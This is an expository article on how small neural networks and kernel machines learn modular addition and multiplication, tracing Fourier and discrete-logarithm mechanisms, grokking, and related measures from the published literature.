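# How neural networks learn modular multiplication, subtraction and polynomials

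## Background: modular operations, grokking and how networks add

Modular arithmetic is the arithmetic of remainders. Pick a whole number p, the modulus, do an ordinary calculation, and keep only the remainder after division by p. Counting then starts again at 0 whenever it reaches p, as the hours do on a clock. The possible results, 0 to p−1, go by the name of residues. Most experiments use a prime p, for which every residue except 0 has a reciprocal, so that division works too. With p = 7 the whole of addition fits in a small table:

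| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **6** | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The same 49 cells can hold the results of other operations. For the pair (5, 4) modulo 7, addition gives 2, subtraction gives 1, multiplication gives 6, division gives 3 (because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5), and the polynomial x² + xy + y² gives 5.

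Since 2022 researchers have trained small neural networks on tables like these to study how networks generalise. Addition is the standard case because researchers have traced how networks compute it, from the input weights to the output scores. How networks compute the other operations is less settled.

### The experiment

The network trains on a random fraction r of all p² input pairs, called the training fraction, and is tested on the rest. It produces p scores (logits), one for each possible answer, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. Each residue is encoded as a separate symbol, and nothing in the encoding indicates that 5 comes after 4 or that either is a number.

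Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the task to filling in a Sudoku. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with r = 0.5. It fitted the training pairs almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it barely generalised before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to do equally well on unseen pairs. They called this late jump in test accuracy, long after training accuracy has reached 100%, grokking. Counting cases of grokking requires a threshold. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, specify that test accuracy must first pass 95% at least 500 epochs (passes through the training set) after the model has fully fitted the training set.

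Most of these experiments use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the training error. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other interventions they tried. Whether grokking requires weight decay depends on the setup. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that their transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got a simpler network to grok using plain gradient descent with no regularisation.

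The delay appears only in some settings. For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues saw it when they trained on 30 to 50% of the data. At 60% and above the network generalised at once, and at 10 or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53 they had to raise the weight decay from 1 to 5 to get any generalisation, and for modulo 401 there was no delay. The one-layer transformers trained on larger fractions learned the same algorithm as the ones that grokked, so the absence of a delay is weak evidence about a network's mechanism.

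### Two architectures

The first network that recurs in this literature is the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding table, shared by a and b, turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers, and another learned vector marks the symbol's position. Four attention heads then move information from a and b to the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the symbols. The next layer has 512 neurons with ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Two matrices then turn the neurons' activity into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The product of these matrices is called the neuron-logit map.

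Gromov's two-layer network has no attention or embedding. Each number is represented by a one-hot vector, which has p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. The input is two of these vectors joined end to end, so its length is 2p. Each hidden neuron has one list of p weights for the first number and another for the second, and training can shape the two lists independently. The one-hot vectors select one weight from each list. The neuron adds these two weights, squares the sum and passes the result to the p outputs through a third list of weights.

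### How a network adds

Addition modulo p is equivalent to rotation around a circle. If the residues are spaced evenly around the circle, with x at the angle 2πx/p, then adding b to a means rotating from a's position by b's angle. The residues can also wrap around the circle k times, with x at the angle 2πkx/p, where k is called the frequency. The transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues adds by rotation in three steps.

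1. The embedding turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and likewise b, for a handful of frequencies k. The sines and cosines of 2πkx/p, periodic in the number x itself, form the additive Fourier basis.
2. Attention and neurons multiply these values and combine the products by the angle-sum identities. Writing w for 2πk/p: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
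3. The neuron-logit map gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), and adds up these scores over the frequencies.

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4. At k = 1 the angles are 257.1° and 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, their sines −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (allowing for rounding), which are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The scores are then:

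| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but 1 and 3 score nearly as high. At p = 113 the runner-up would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, which is far too small a margin to rely on. Adding more frequencies widens the margin, because they all peak at the right answer but score the other answers differently.

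The evidence that a real network works like this is unusually good. In the main model of Nanda and colleagues, waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) reproduced the neuron-logit map with an error under 0.55% of its size, and the formula in step 3 with these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply, while deleting everything else reduced the test loss by 70%. Four more runs from other random starting weights each used a different set of three or four frequencies, so two networks can run the same algorithm with no frequency in common.

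The five frequencies also made it possible to track how the mechanism formed. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. Between then and epoch 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the waves instead of memorisation, but test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

Sager and colleagues varied the training method and found the same wave-based computation under every method that produced grokking on addition, though the number of neurons involved varied a good deal. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant, the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying them. Later work disputes that it is a separate algorithm.

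### Weights one can write down

Gromov went a step further and gave a formula for weights that solve the task with no training. Call the inputs n and m and the candidate answer q. A hidden neuron with frequency k has three phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which shift its waves sideways. Set

A = 2πkn/p + φ₁, B = 2πkm/p + φ₂, C = 2πkq/p + φ₃.

The neuron's weight for the first input is cos A, for the second cos B, and its weight to answer q is cos C. Adding and squaring gives

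(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B).

Only cos(A+B) contains n+m. The square has manufactured the product of two cosines that the angle-sum identity needs, with no attention required, but it has also produced four terms that nobody wants. Multiplying by cos C splits every wave in two, one with +q and one with −q, and the constant 1 becomes a wave in q alone. That makes nine waves per neuron. Now impose the phase condition φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ and see which phase each wave keeps:

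| Wave in | Strength | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| n+m−q | ½ | 0 |
| n+m+q | ½ | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| n−m−q | ½ | −2φ₂ |
| n−m+q | ½ | 2φ₁ |
| 2n−q | ¼ | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| 2n+q | ¼ | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2m−q | ¼ | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2m+q | ¼ | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| q | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

(Gromov's printed expansion has φ₁ in the 2m waves where the algebra gives φ₂, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The output at q is the sum of these waves over N neurons whose frequencies cover the full range evenly and whose φ₁ and φ₂ are random. The first wave has the same phase in every neuron, so it adds up to N/2 at q = n+m and cancels at every other q. Each of the other eight has a random phase in each neuron, so its sum grows only like the square root of N. With enough neurons, the output is therefore clearly largest at q = n+m.

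Training finds nearly the same weights as the formula. Gromov measured φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ in trained networks and found that its distribution peaked sharply at 0. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, presumably because training can adjust the phases so that unwanted terms cancel better than they do with random phases.

The table also shows what changes when both inputs must use the same weights. Then φ₁ = φ₂, the condition becomes φ₃ = 2φ₁, and the waves in 2n−q and 2m−q no longer cancel because they lose their random phase. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such a network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* and derived false peaks at the answers 2n and 2m, half as high as the true peak. In their trained networks, the output phase was twice the input phase, as the condition requires. The false peaks don't reduce accuracy,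 since the true peak is still higher, and they aren't evidence of a second algorithm.

Squaring simplifies the algebra, but most trained networks use ReLU. Substituting the square for ReLU seems safe. He and colleagues took a network trained with ReLU modulo 23 and swapped the activation after training. The network still got every answer right with the square or the absolute value, but only about 4% with the cube, which is chance. Accuracy depends on the even part of the activation, the part that is the same for x and −x. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) report in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that first-layer neurons in transformers also receive input in Gromov's form, a cosine in a plus a cosine in b. In their networks, the two phases agree when the architecture adds the two embeddings and vary independently when it concatenates them.

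It is harder to explain why training produces waves at all. He et al. describe a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. All frequencies grow from the random starting weights, and the one that starts out strongest and with its phases best aligned outgrows the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats the question as not fully explained, because the fact that waves can represent addition does not imply that training must find them.

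### Spectra and the inverse participation ratio

If p is odd, any list of p numbers, such as a neuron's weights for the first input, can be written as a constant plus a wave, a multiple of cos(2πkx/p + φ), for each k from 1 to (p−1)/2. The strengths of these waves, listed by k, are the list's Fourier spectrum. The spectrum is roughly flat for random weights and has one tall peak for a neuron that has learned addition.

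The inverse participation ratio (IPR) condenses this into one number. Gromov takes the Fourier coefficients w of a neuron's weights and computes

IPR = Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²,

then averages over neurons. If a single coefficient holds everything, the IPR is 1; if D coefficients share equally, it is 1/D. In his runs it climbed slowly from the start of training and much faster around the time of grokking.

The IPR depends on what counts as one coefficient. A perfect wave has an IPR of 1 if the sine and cosine of the same frequency are combined into one strength. If they count separately, its IPR is between ½ and 1, depending on its phase. In the complex version of the transform, which lists every wave under both k and −k, its IPR is exactly ½. These values follow from the formula and are not a published finding. An IPR of 0.5 can therefore mean that a neuron has a single frequency or that it is split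 between two. Sager and colleagues use "participation ratio" for a different quantity, which measures how evenly the outgoing weights are spread over neurons and does not involve frequencies.

### Relabelling

The network receives only arbitrary symbols, so the names of the residues don't affect training. If someone shuffles the names before training a one-hot network on addition, the network learns just as well. Its weights still form waves when the symbols are listed in the order of their original residues, but they look like noise when the symbols are listed by their new names.

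An operation that does not look like addition may be addition with its inputs and outputs renamed. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication of nonzero residues modulo p is such a case, and Gromov extended his weights to a family of others. In general, an operation f reduces to addition if f(x, y) = h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), where g₁ and g₂ rename the inputs, h turns the sum into the answer, and the sum is taken modulo a number about as large as p. Without this size limit, every operation would qualify, because x + py modulo p² gives each pair (x, y) its own sum, and h could then assign any answer to each pair.

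*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) examines how far the explanations found for addition hold for other modular operations. Algebra can show which operations reduce to addition when the numbers are relabelled, but not whether a network trained on one of them learns the relabelling and adds.

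## Multiplication: how a network can multiply by adding logarithms

Ordinary logarithms turn products into sums, since log(xy) = log x + log y. Nonzero residues modulo a prime have logarithms with the same property, so relabeling each residue with its logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

### Logarithms of residues

The powers of 3 modulo 7, for exponents 0 through 5, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every nonzero residue exactly once. A number whose powers produce every nonzero residue modulo a prime is called a primitive root. Every prime has at least one, but not every residue qualifies. For example, 2 is not a primitive root modulo 7, because its powers repeat 1, 2, 4 and never reach 3, 5 or 6.

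Given a primitive root g, the discrete logarithm of x is the exponent e, between 0 and p−2, for which g to the power e equals x modulo p. For p = 7 and g = 3:

| Residue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 means adding their logarithms, which happen to also be 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and the residue with logarithm 3 is 6. Direct calculation gives the same answer, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

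The logarithms add modulo p−1, not modulo p, because the powers of g cycle through the p−1 nonzero residues. Reducing the sum 9 modulo 7 instead of modulo 6 would give the logarithm 2 and therefore the wrong product, 3² = 9 ≡ 2 (mod 7). Zero has no logarithm, since no power of 3 is divisible by 7.

If the rows and columns of the multiplication table follow the order of the logarithms, the addition underneath becomes visible:

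| × | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **6** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **5** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the left, exactly as in an addition table.

The choice of primitive root makes little difference. With 5 instead of 3, every logarithm modulo 7 is 5 times the old one, reduced modulo 6. A wave in the old logarithm is still a single wave in the new one, but with a different frequency. Two papers that use different primitive roots can therefore list different frequencies for the same network.

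Relabelling each nonzero residue by its logarithm turns multiplication modulo 97 exactly into addition modulo 96. Since names do not affect the training of a one-hot network, it must typically learn to multiply the nonzero residues in the same way that it learns to add modulo 96. This is a deduction from the symmetry of the setup, not a published finding. It leaves open what networks do with 0, and whether they learn addition modulo 96, an even number with many divisors, in the same way as addition modulo a prime.

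*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) gives a hint that the second point matters. It compared addition modulo 97 with multiplication modulo 97, leaving out every pair that contained a 0. Both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron grokked faster on multiplication, with the transformer taking 0.69 times as long as on addition. Without the zeros, the multiplication task was addition modulo 96 under other names, so the gap may come from the difference between 96 and 97 rather than from multiplication being easier. A run on addition modulo 96 would tell the two explanations apart.

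### Weights that multiply

Gromov found that his two-layer network could learn multiplication, but reported that he had no formula for the weights. His formulas covered sums of renamed inputs modulo p, whereas logarithms add modulo p−1. A year later, Doshi, He and colleagues, including Gromov, supplied the formula in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024).

Their construction keeps Gromov's architecture and squaring activation and replaces each number by its logarithm. For inputs n and m, a candidate answer q and a neuron with frequency k, set

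A = 2πk·log n/(p−1) + φ₁, B = 2πk·log m/(p−1) + φ₂, C = 2πk·log q/(p−1) + φ₁ + φ₂.

The neuron's weight is S·cos A for the first input, S·cos B for the second, and S·cos C for answer q, where S is a scale factor. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random. Doshi and colleagues state the formula for products of powers, such as n²m³, where the only change is that each logarithm is multiplied by its exponent.

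The neuron contributes S³(cos A + cos B)² cos C to the score of q. This product expands into the same nine waves as for addition, with logarithms in place of the numbers. Only ½ cos(A+B−C) has the same phase in every neuron, because φ₁ and φ₂ cancel and leave the angle 2πk(log n + log m − log q)/(p−1). With S³ = 2/(N−1), where N−1 neurons carry waves, the sum over neurons is

(1/(N−1)) Σ cos(2πk(log n + log m − log q)/(p−1)).

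It equals 1 when log q = log n + log m modulo p−1, which means q = nm, and it is close to 0 for every other q if the frequencies cover the range evenly.

The other eight waves would favour other answers if their phases did not scramble them. Translated back from logarithms, these answers are n², m², n/m, m/n, 1/(nm), 1/n², 1/m² and 1. Networks with a shared embedding should show half-height peaks at n² and m² when they multiply. This prediction is deduced from the algebra that gives false peaks at 2n and 2m for addition, and it offers a simple test of whether a network works with logarithms.

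### The treatment of 0

At p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs, of which 193 contain a 0. The answer to all of these is 0, and every other answer occurs 96 times, about half as often. A network that handles logarithms perfectly but gets every pair with a 0 wrong still scores 97.9%. If accuracy is just under 98%, it is therefore worth checking the pairs with a 0 before attributing the errors to imperfect waves.

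Doshi and colleagues add one separate neuron for these pairs. It has weight 1 for a 0 in either position and weight 1 to the answer 0, and all its other weights are 0. The wave neurons have weight 0 for the input 0 and for the answer 0. If exactly one input is 0, the separate neuron gives the answer 0 a score of 1, while the wave neurons that respond to the other input produce only small random scores for the nonzero answers. If both inputs are 0, the score is (1+1)² = 4. (The paper gives 1 here too, but nothing depends on it.)

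The size of the random scores depends on S, and here the paper contains a misprint that matters to anyone who copies the formula into code. It prints S as 2/(N−1) to the power −1/3. The derivation in its own appendix has the factor 2/(N−1) in front of the sum, which requires the power +1/3, because three weights multiply together. For pairs without a 0 the sign makes no difference, since a common factor does not change which answer scores highest. For pairs with one 0 it is fatal. With N = 500 and the correct exponent, the random scores are typically about 0.04, well below the separate neuron's 1. With the printed exponent they are about 2,400, and the network gets nearly all of these pairs wrong. (The estimates follow from the formula, with independent random phases.)

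Other researchers remove 0 from the data. Nguyen (2026) did this in *The Discrete-Log Clock* for a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 and found that its embedding is also periodic in the logarithm. Removing 0 makes the relabelling exact, but it also leaves out multiplication by 0, the only part of the task that addition does not explain.

### The trained network

To see whether training finds such weights, Doshi and colleagues trained a network of width 500 on multiplication modulo 97, using half the pairs, the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 5.0. The network grokked. For each neuron's three lists of weights, they dropped the entries for 0, sorted the rest by the logarithm of the number each belongs to, and computed the IPR. The average IPR rose steadily during training, and by the end the neurons' IPRs had moved from the low values of random weights to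 the higher values of periodic ones.

Reproducing the number requires counting each wave once, not under both k and −k, because the paper assigns its ideal weights an IPR of 1. The paper's printed definition of the IPR for the first-layer weights also uses different norms and exponents from the one for the output weights, presumably by mistake.

The match is good evidence that single neurons carry waves in the logarithm, because the order of the weights was not chosen to fit the data. Someone free to reorder 96 weights could make almost any list look smooth, but here the algebra determines the order, apart from the choice of primitive root. The modulus 97 has 32 primitive roots, and all of them give the same IPR because changing the root only permutes the frequencies.

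The IPR is weaker evidence of how the neurons produce the answer. It is calculated separately for each of a neuron's three lists, so it would be just as high if the lists had three different frequencies, and such a neuron could not compute a product the way the formula does. It also doesn't measure phases, although the construction depends on the output phase being φ₁ + φ₂. Gromov checked this for addition with a histogram, and the same histogram would be easy to make here after reordering. The calculation also leaves out the entries for 0, so it cannot show whether the trained network handles 0 with one separate neuron or with many.

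### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, obtained the same kind of structure from a method that has no neurons and uses no gradient descent. Their starting point was a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input by measuring its similarity to every training input. A fixed formula, the kernel, defines similarity, so an ordinary kernel machine cannot learn which features of the input matter. A recursive feature machine gets round this with a feature matrix M that changes from round to round. With the quadratic kernel, the similarity of two inputs x and z is (xᵀMz)². Each round has three steps:

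1. Fit the kernel machine to the training pairs exactly.
2. Measure how strongly its outputs react to small changes in each of the 2p input entries, and average the products of these reactions over the training pairs. The resulting 2p × 2p table is large where the predictor reacts to two entries together.
3. Take the matrix square root of this table as the new M.

The training error is zero in every round, so it cannot show progress. Modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100% for multiplication, addition, subtraction and division.

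Two of the feature matrix's four p × p blocks describe how a residue in the first position interacts with one in the second. For addition, these blocks show stripes in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, a structure called circulant. (Mallinar and colleagues use the word for shifts in either direction.) For multiplication, the same blocks have no visible pattern at first. Sorting the rows and columns by their logarithm to base 2 makes the stripes appear. Each entry then depends only on the ratio of its row and column residues, or only on their product, depending on the direction of the stripes.

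Row 0 and column 0 of these blocks contain only zeros, and Mallinar and colleagues leave them in place. This fits the task, because when one input is 0, the other has no effect on the answer. They also prove that a block that is circulant in the order given by one primitive root is circulant in the order given by every other, so the choice of root doesn't matter.

The stripes formed gradually. The deviation from a perfect circulant fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds, while the test loss barely moved. So the sudden jump in accuracy came at the end of a slow change in the features, as in the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied.

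They also found the stripes in neural networks. They trained two-layer networks with squaring activation modulo 61 and computed a matrix of how closely the first-layer weights for each pair of input entries agree across neurons. After reordering, this matrix was block-circulant for multiplication too, and its correlation with the network's gradient-based feature matrix was 0.924. This supports the result of Doshi and colleagues with a different modulus and measure.

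Spectra and stripes are only correlational evidence, but a further experiment comes closer to showing that models learn multiplication because of the logarithmic order. Mallinar and colleagues filled a circulant matrix with random numbers, arranged it in logarithmic order and used it to transform the inputs before training. An ordinary kernel machine, with no feature learning, then learned multiplication and did better than the recursive machine that had to find its own features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs with the transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within a few hundred epochs, with little delay, whereas networks with plain one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000. Since the matrix entries were random, no particular set of frequencies can have been responsible.

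This has less theoretical support. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices uses the Fourier method to compute its answers, and that this also holds for multiplication after reordering. But the proof assumes that the training set contains every pair, and it uses a separate matrix for each answer. The actual machine generalises from a fraction of the pairs and uses one matrix for all answers.

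They also describe a much more compact solution, which needs only two coordinates per input. It places each nonzero residue on a circle at the angle 2π·log x/(p−1), places 0 at the centre, and treats the points as complex numbers. Multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles, and multiplying any point by the centre gives the centre. Neither the recursive machines nor the networks learned anything this compact (their features were not low-rank), so the existence of a compact solution is weak evidence that training will find one.

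Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, found that kernel machines can also fail on multiplication when trained on nearly all the data. They worked modulo 61 and left out 0, which gave 3,600 pairs. For any nonzero residue x, swapping each pair (a, b) for (b/x, ax) keeps the product the same and leaves the 60 pairs with b = ax unchanged. When they held out one such set of 60 pairs and trained on the rest, test accuracy was 0%. Removing 20 random pairs from the training set as well raised accuracy to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. The quadratic kernel needed 200 removals to reach 97%.

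Less data helped because it broke a symmetry. In the original split, every training pair's partner was also in the training set and had the same answer. The machine's features captured little besides this exchange of partners, which gives no information about pairs that it leaves unchanged. Random splits avoid this problem. This result doesn't settle whether neural networks have the same problem, and Tomàs and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently on the same split.

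### Composite moduli

Everything so far needs a prime modulus. Modulo 15, multiples of 3 or 5 have no reciprocal. The other eight residues (1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14) do, and are called units. Multiplying two units gives a unit, but no primitive root generates all eight, because the fourth power of every unit is 1, so each unit has at most four distinct powers. In general, a composite modulus has a primitive root only if it is 4, a power of an odd prime, or twice such a power.

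Two logarithms can do what one cannot. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a residue modulo 15 is fixed by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use an approximate form of this theorem to describe how networks add.) Both 3 and 5 are primes with 2 as a primitive root. The number 7 has remainders 1 and 2, so its logarithms are 0 and 1. The number 8 has remainders 2 and 3, with logarithms 1 and 3. Adding them modulo 2 and modulo 4 gives 1 and 0, which are the logarithms of the remainders 2 and 1, and these belong to 11. Indeed, 56 leaves 11. A neuron could carry a wave in both logarithms at once, and the expansion above would go through unchanged, since it only requires angles that add. (This construction is a deduction from standard number theory.)

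Residues without a reciprocal are harder. Modulo 15, one of the remainders modulo 3 and 5 can be 0 while the other is not. In 7 × 10 = 10, the remainder modulo 5 is 0, but the network still has to get the remainder modulo 3 right, so a single neuron for 0 is no longer enough. When a prime divides the modulus more than once, the product can be 0 modulo a power of that prime even though neither factor is, as in 2 × 2 = 0 modulo 4. Residues without a reciprocal can also be common. Both factors have a reciprocal in 97% of pairs modulo 61, but in only 7% modulo 60.

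Different numbers can also give the same product when multiplied by a factor that has no reciprocal. For example, 5 × 15 and 13 × 15 both leave 15 modulo 60. Any multiple of 15 leaves 0, 15, 30 or 45, so a network given a 15 can narrow 60 answers down to four without knowing the other number. With a prime modulus, a nonzero input alone does not narrow down the answer. Shared answers like these may speed up the start of training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* studied addition with some of the answers replaced by random ones, which also makes some pairs with the same first number share an answer, and found that the loss at first fell faster on the randomised pairs than on the correct ones. It is not known whether the same happens for multiplication modulo a composite number, and there appears to be no published analysis of the mechanism a network learns for that task.

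There is some evidence that networks trained on addition can split a composite modulus into its prime factors. *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo products of distinct primes, such as 15 or 385, using inputs with a separate channel for each prime from 3 to 23. Removing the channel of a prime that divides the modulus lowered accuracy by 0.29 to 0.88, while removing any other channel had no detectable effect in 77% of the configurations. But the split was built into the inputs, and a network that multiplies one-hot inputs would have to find both the split and a logarithm for each part. One could test for this modulo 15 by arranging each neuron's weights for the eight units in a grid of two rows and four columns, by their logarithms modulo 3 and modulo 5, and checking whether they form a single two-dimensional wave.

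## Multiplication: choosing the Fourier basis in which a trained network can be read

Doshi and colleagues found waves in a network that multiplies, but only after sorting its weights by logarithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, published the same year by Hiroki Furuta and colleagues, left the residues in numerical order. Its one-layer transformers learned to multiply modulo 97, with 0 included, from 30% of the pairs. They used all the additive frequencies about equally, unlike networks that add, which use only a handful, and the cosines were stronger than the sines. Furuta and colleagues interpreted this as a different kind of representation, but did not claim to have worked out the algorithm.

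Both findings could be true of the same network. A wave in the logarithm of x is not a wave in x, so weights that look simple in one basis can look dense in the other.

### Frequency density and coefficient ratio

Furuta and colleagues summarise a spectrum with two numbers. For each frequency k, they multiply each residue t's embedding vector by cos(2πkt/p) and add the results. The length of this sum is the strength of the cosine at k, and the length of the same sum with sines is the strength of the sine. At p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so the spectrum has 96 strengths.

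Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of these strengths that exceed half the maximum, with the maximum taken separately for cosines and sines. It is low if a few frequencies dominate. Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) is the smaller of the two strengths at each frequency divided by the larger, averaged over frequencies. It is 1 if sines and cosines are equally strong and near 0 if one kind is almost absent, whichever kind that is.

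FFD fell and FCR stayed high in networks learning addition, while in networks learning multiplication FCR fell and FFD stayed at 1.0. Each drop came at about the same time as the rise in test accuracy, so Furuta and colleagues proposed FFD and FCR as progress measures.

However, an FFD of 1.0 does not, on its own, show whether a network has learned something in another basis or learned nothing. Random vectors of 128 numbers have roughly equal strengths at all frequencies, so an untrained embedding should score close to 1 too. The FFD also did not change in networks that failed to learn x² + xy + y².

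The printed formula for the measures sums over only the first half of the residues, while the published example code sums over all p. Following the code is safer when reimplementing the measures, because over half the residues, a list that is symmetric in x and −x can have large sine coefficients, which would make the cosine bias harder to see.

### The same weights in logarithmic order

In a paper presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, Nguyen tested whether the density comes from the choice of basis. Nguyen kept the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues and changed only the task, which was to multiply pairs of numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. The training set contained 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs. The network had memorised them by about epoch 500. Its test loss fell sharply between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, and it ended with 100% test accuracy.

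The analysis has four steps:

1. Take the embedding matrix, with 112 rows of 128 numbers, and compute its spectrum twice: once with the rows in numerical order and once in the order of their logarithms to base 3. Combine the sine and cosine at each frequency into one strength.
2. Measure how unequal the strengths are. Frequencies with more than five times the median strength count as key frequencies.
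3. Record each neuron's activity for all 112 × 112 pairs and compute a two-dimensional spectrum in each basis. A neuron counts as tuned if more than 85% of its energy (the squared strengths) is at a single frequency.
4. Split the embedding into its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and plot them in logarithmic order to see whether they form waves.

| | Additive basis | Multiplicative basis |
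|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Inverse participation ratio | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47, 56 |
| Neurons tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Mean share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 0.054 | 0.925 |

Several of the principal components also turned into recognisable waves in logarithmic order. In numerical order they looked like noise.

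The Gini coefficient is better known as a measure of income inequality. With n strengths sorted from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, it is

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (nΣxᵢ).

Equal strengths give 0. If m of the n frequencies share everything equally and the rest are silent, G = 1 − m/n, so four perfect peaks among 56 frequencies would give 0.93. Nguyen's 0.579 looks disappointing by comparison, but the formula adds up strengths rather than energies, so a faint background counts for a lot. Four equal peaks over a background at 4% of their height give a Gini coefficient of about 0.58, and yet the peaks hold 98% of the energy. The same imaginary spectrum has energy spread over an effective 4.2 frequencies, close to the 4.1 in the table. (These figures follow from the formulas and are not in the paper.)

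That comparison also shows that Nguyen's inverse participation ratio rises with the number of effective frequencies, while Gromov's falls. Nguyen's ratio counts those frequencies, so 52.7 means almost all of the 56 and 4.1 means about four.

In further runs, Nguyen found sparse multiplicative spectra, with four to seven key frequencies, for ten primes between 59 and 113. At p = 113, about 80% of random seeds gave the same mechanism, with Gini coefficients from 0.45 to 0.61, though the key frequencies varied from run to run.

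### Why a wave in the logarithm looks dense

Number theory explains the flat additive spectrum. The argument is easiest with complex numbers. For a frequency k that isn't a multiple of p − 1, set

χ(x) = exp(2πik·log x/(p−1)), with χ(0) = 0.

This is a multiplicative character, and its real and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine of the logarithm. Because logarithms turn products into sums, χ(xy) = χ(x)χ(y). The coefficient of χ at the additive frequency j is

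S(j) = Σ χ(x)·exp(−2πijx/p), summed over all x.

For nonzero j, put y = jx. As x runs through the nonzero residues, so does y, and χ(x) = χ(y)/χ(j). Hence S(j) = S(1)/χ(j). Dividing by χ(j) only rotates a complex number, so S(j) has the same size for every nonzero j. Number theorists call these sums Gauss sums. By conservation of energy, the squares |S(j)|² add up to p(p−1). Since S(0) is 0 and the other p−1 values have equal size, each of them has size √p.

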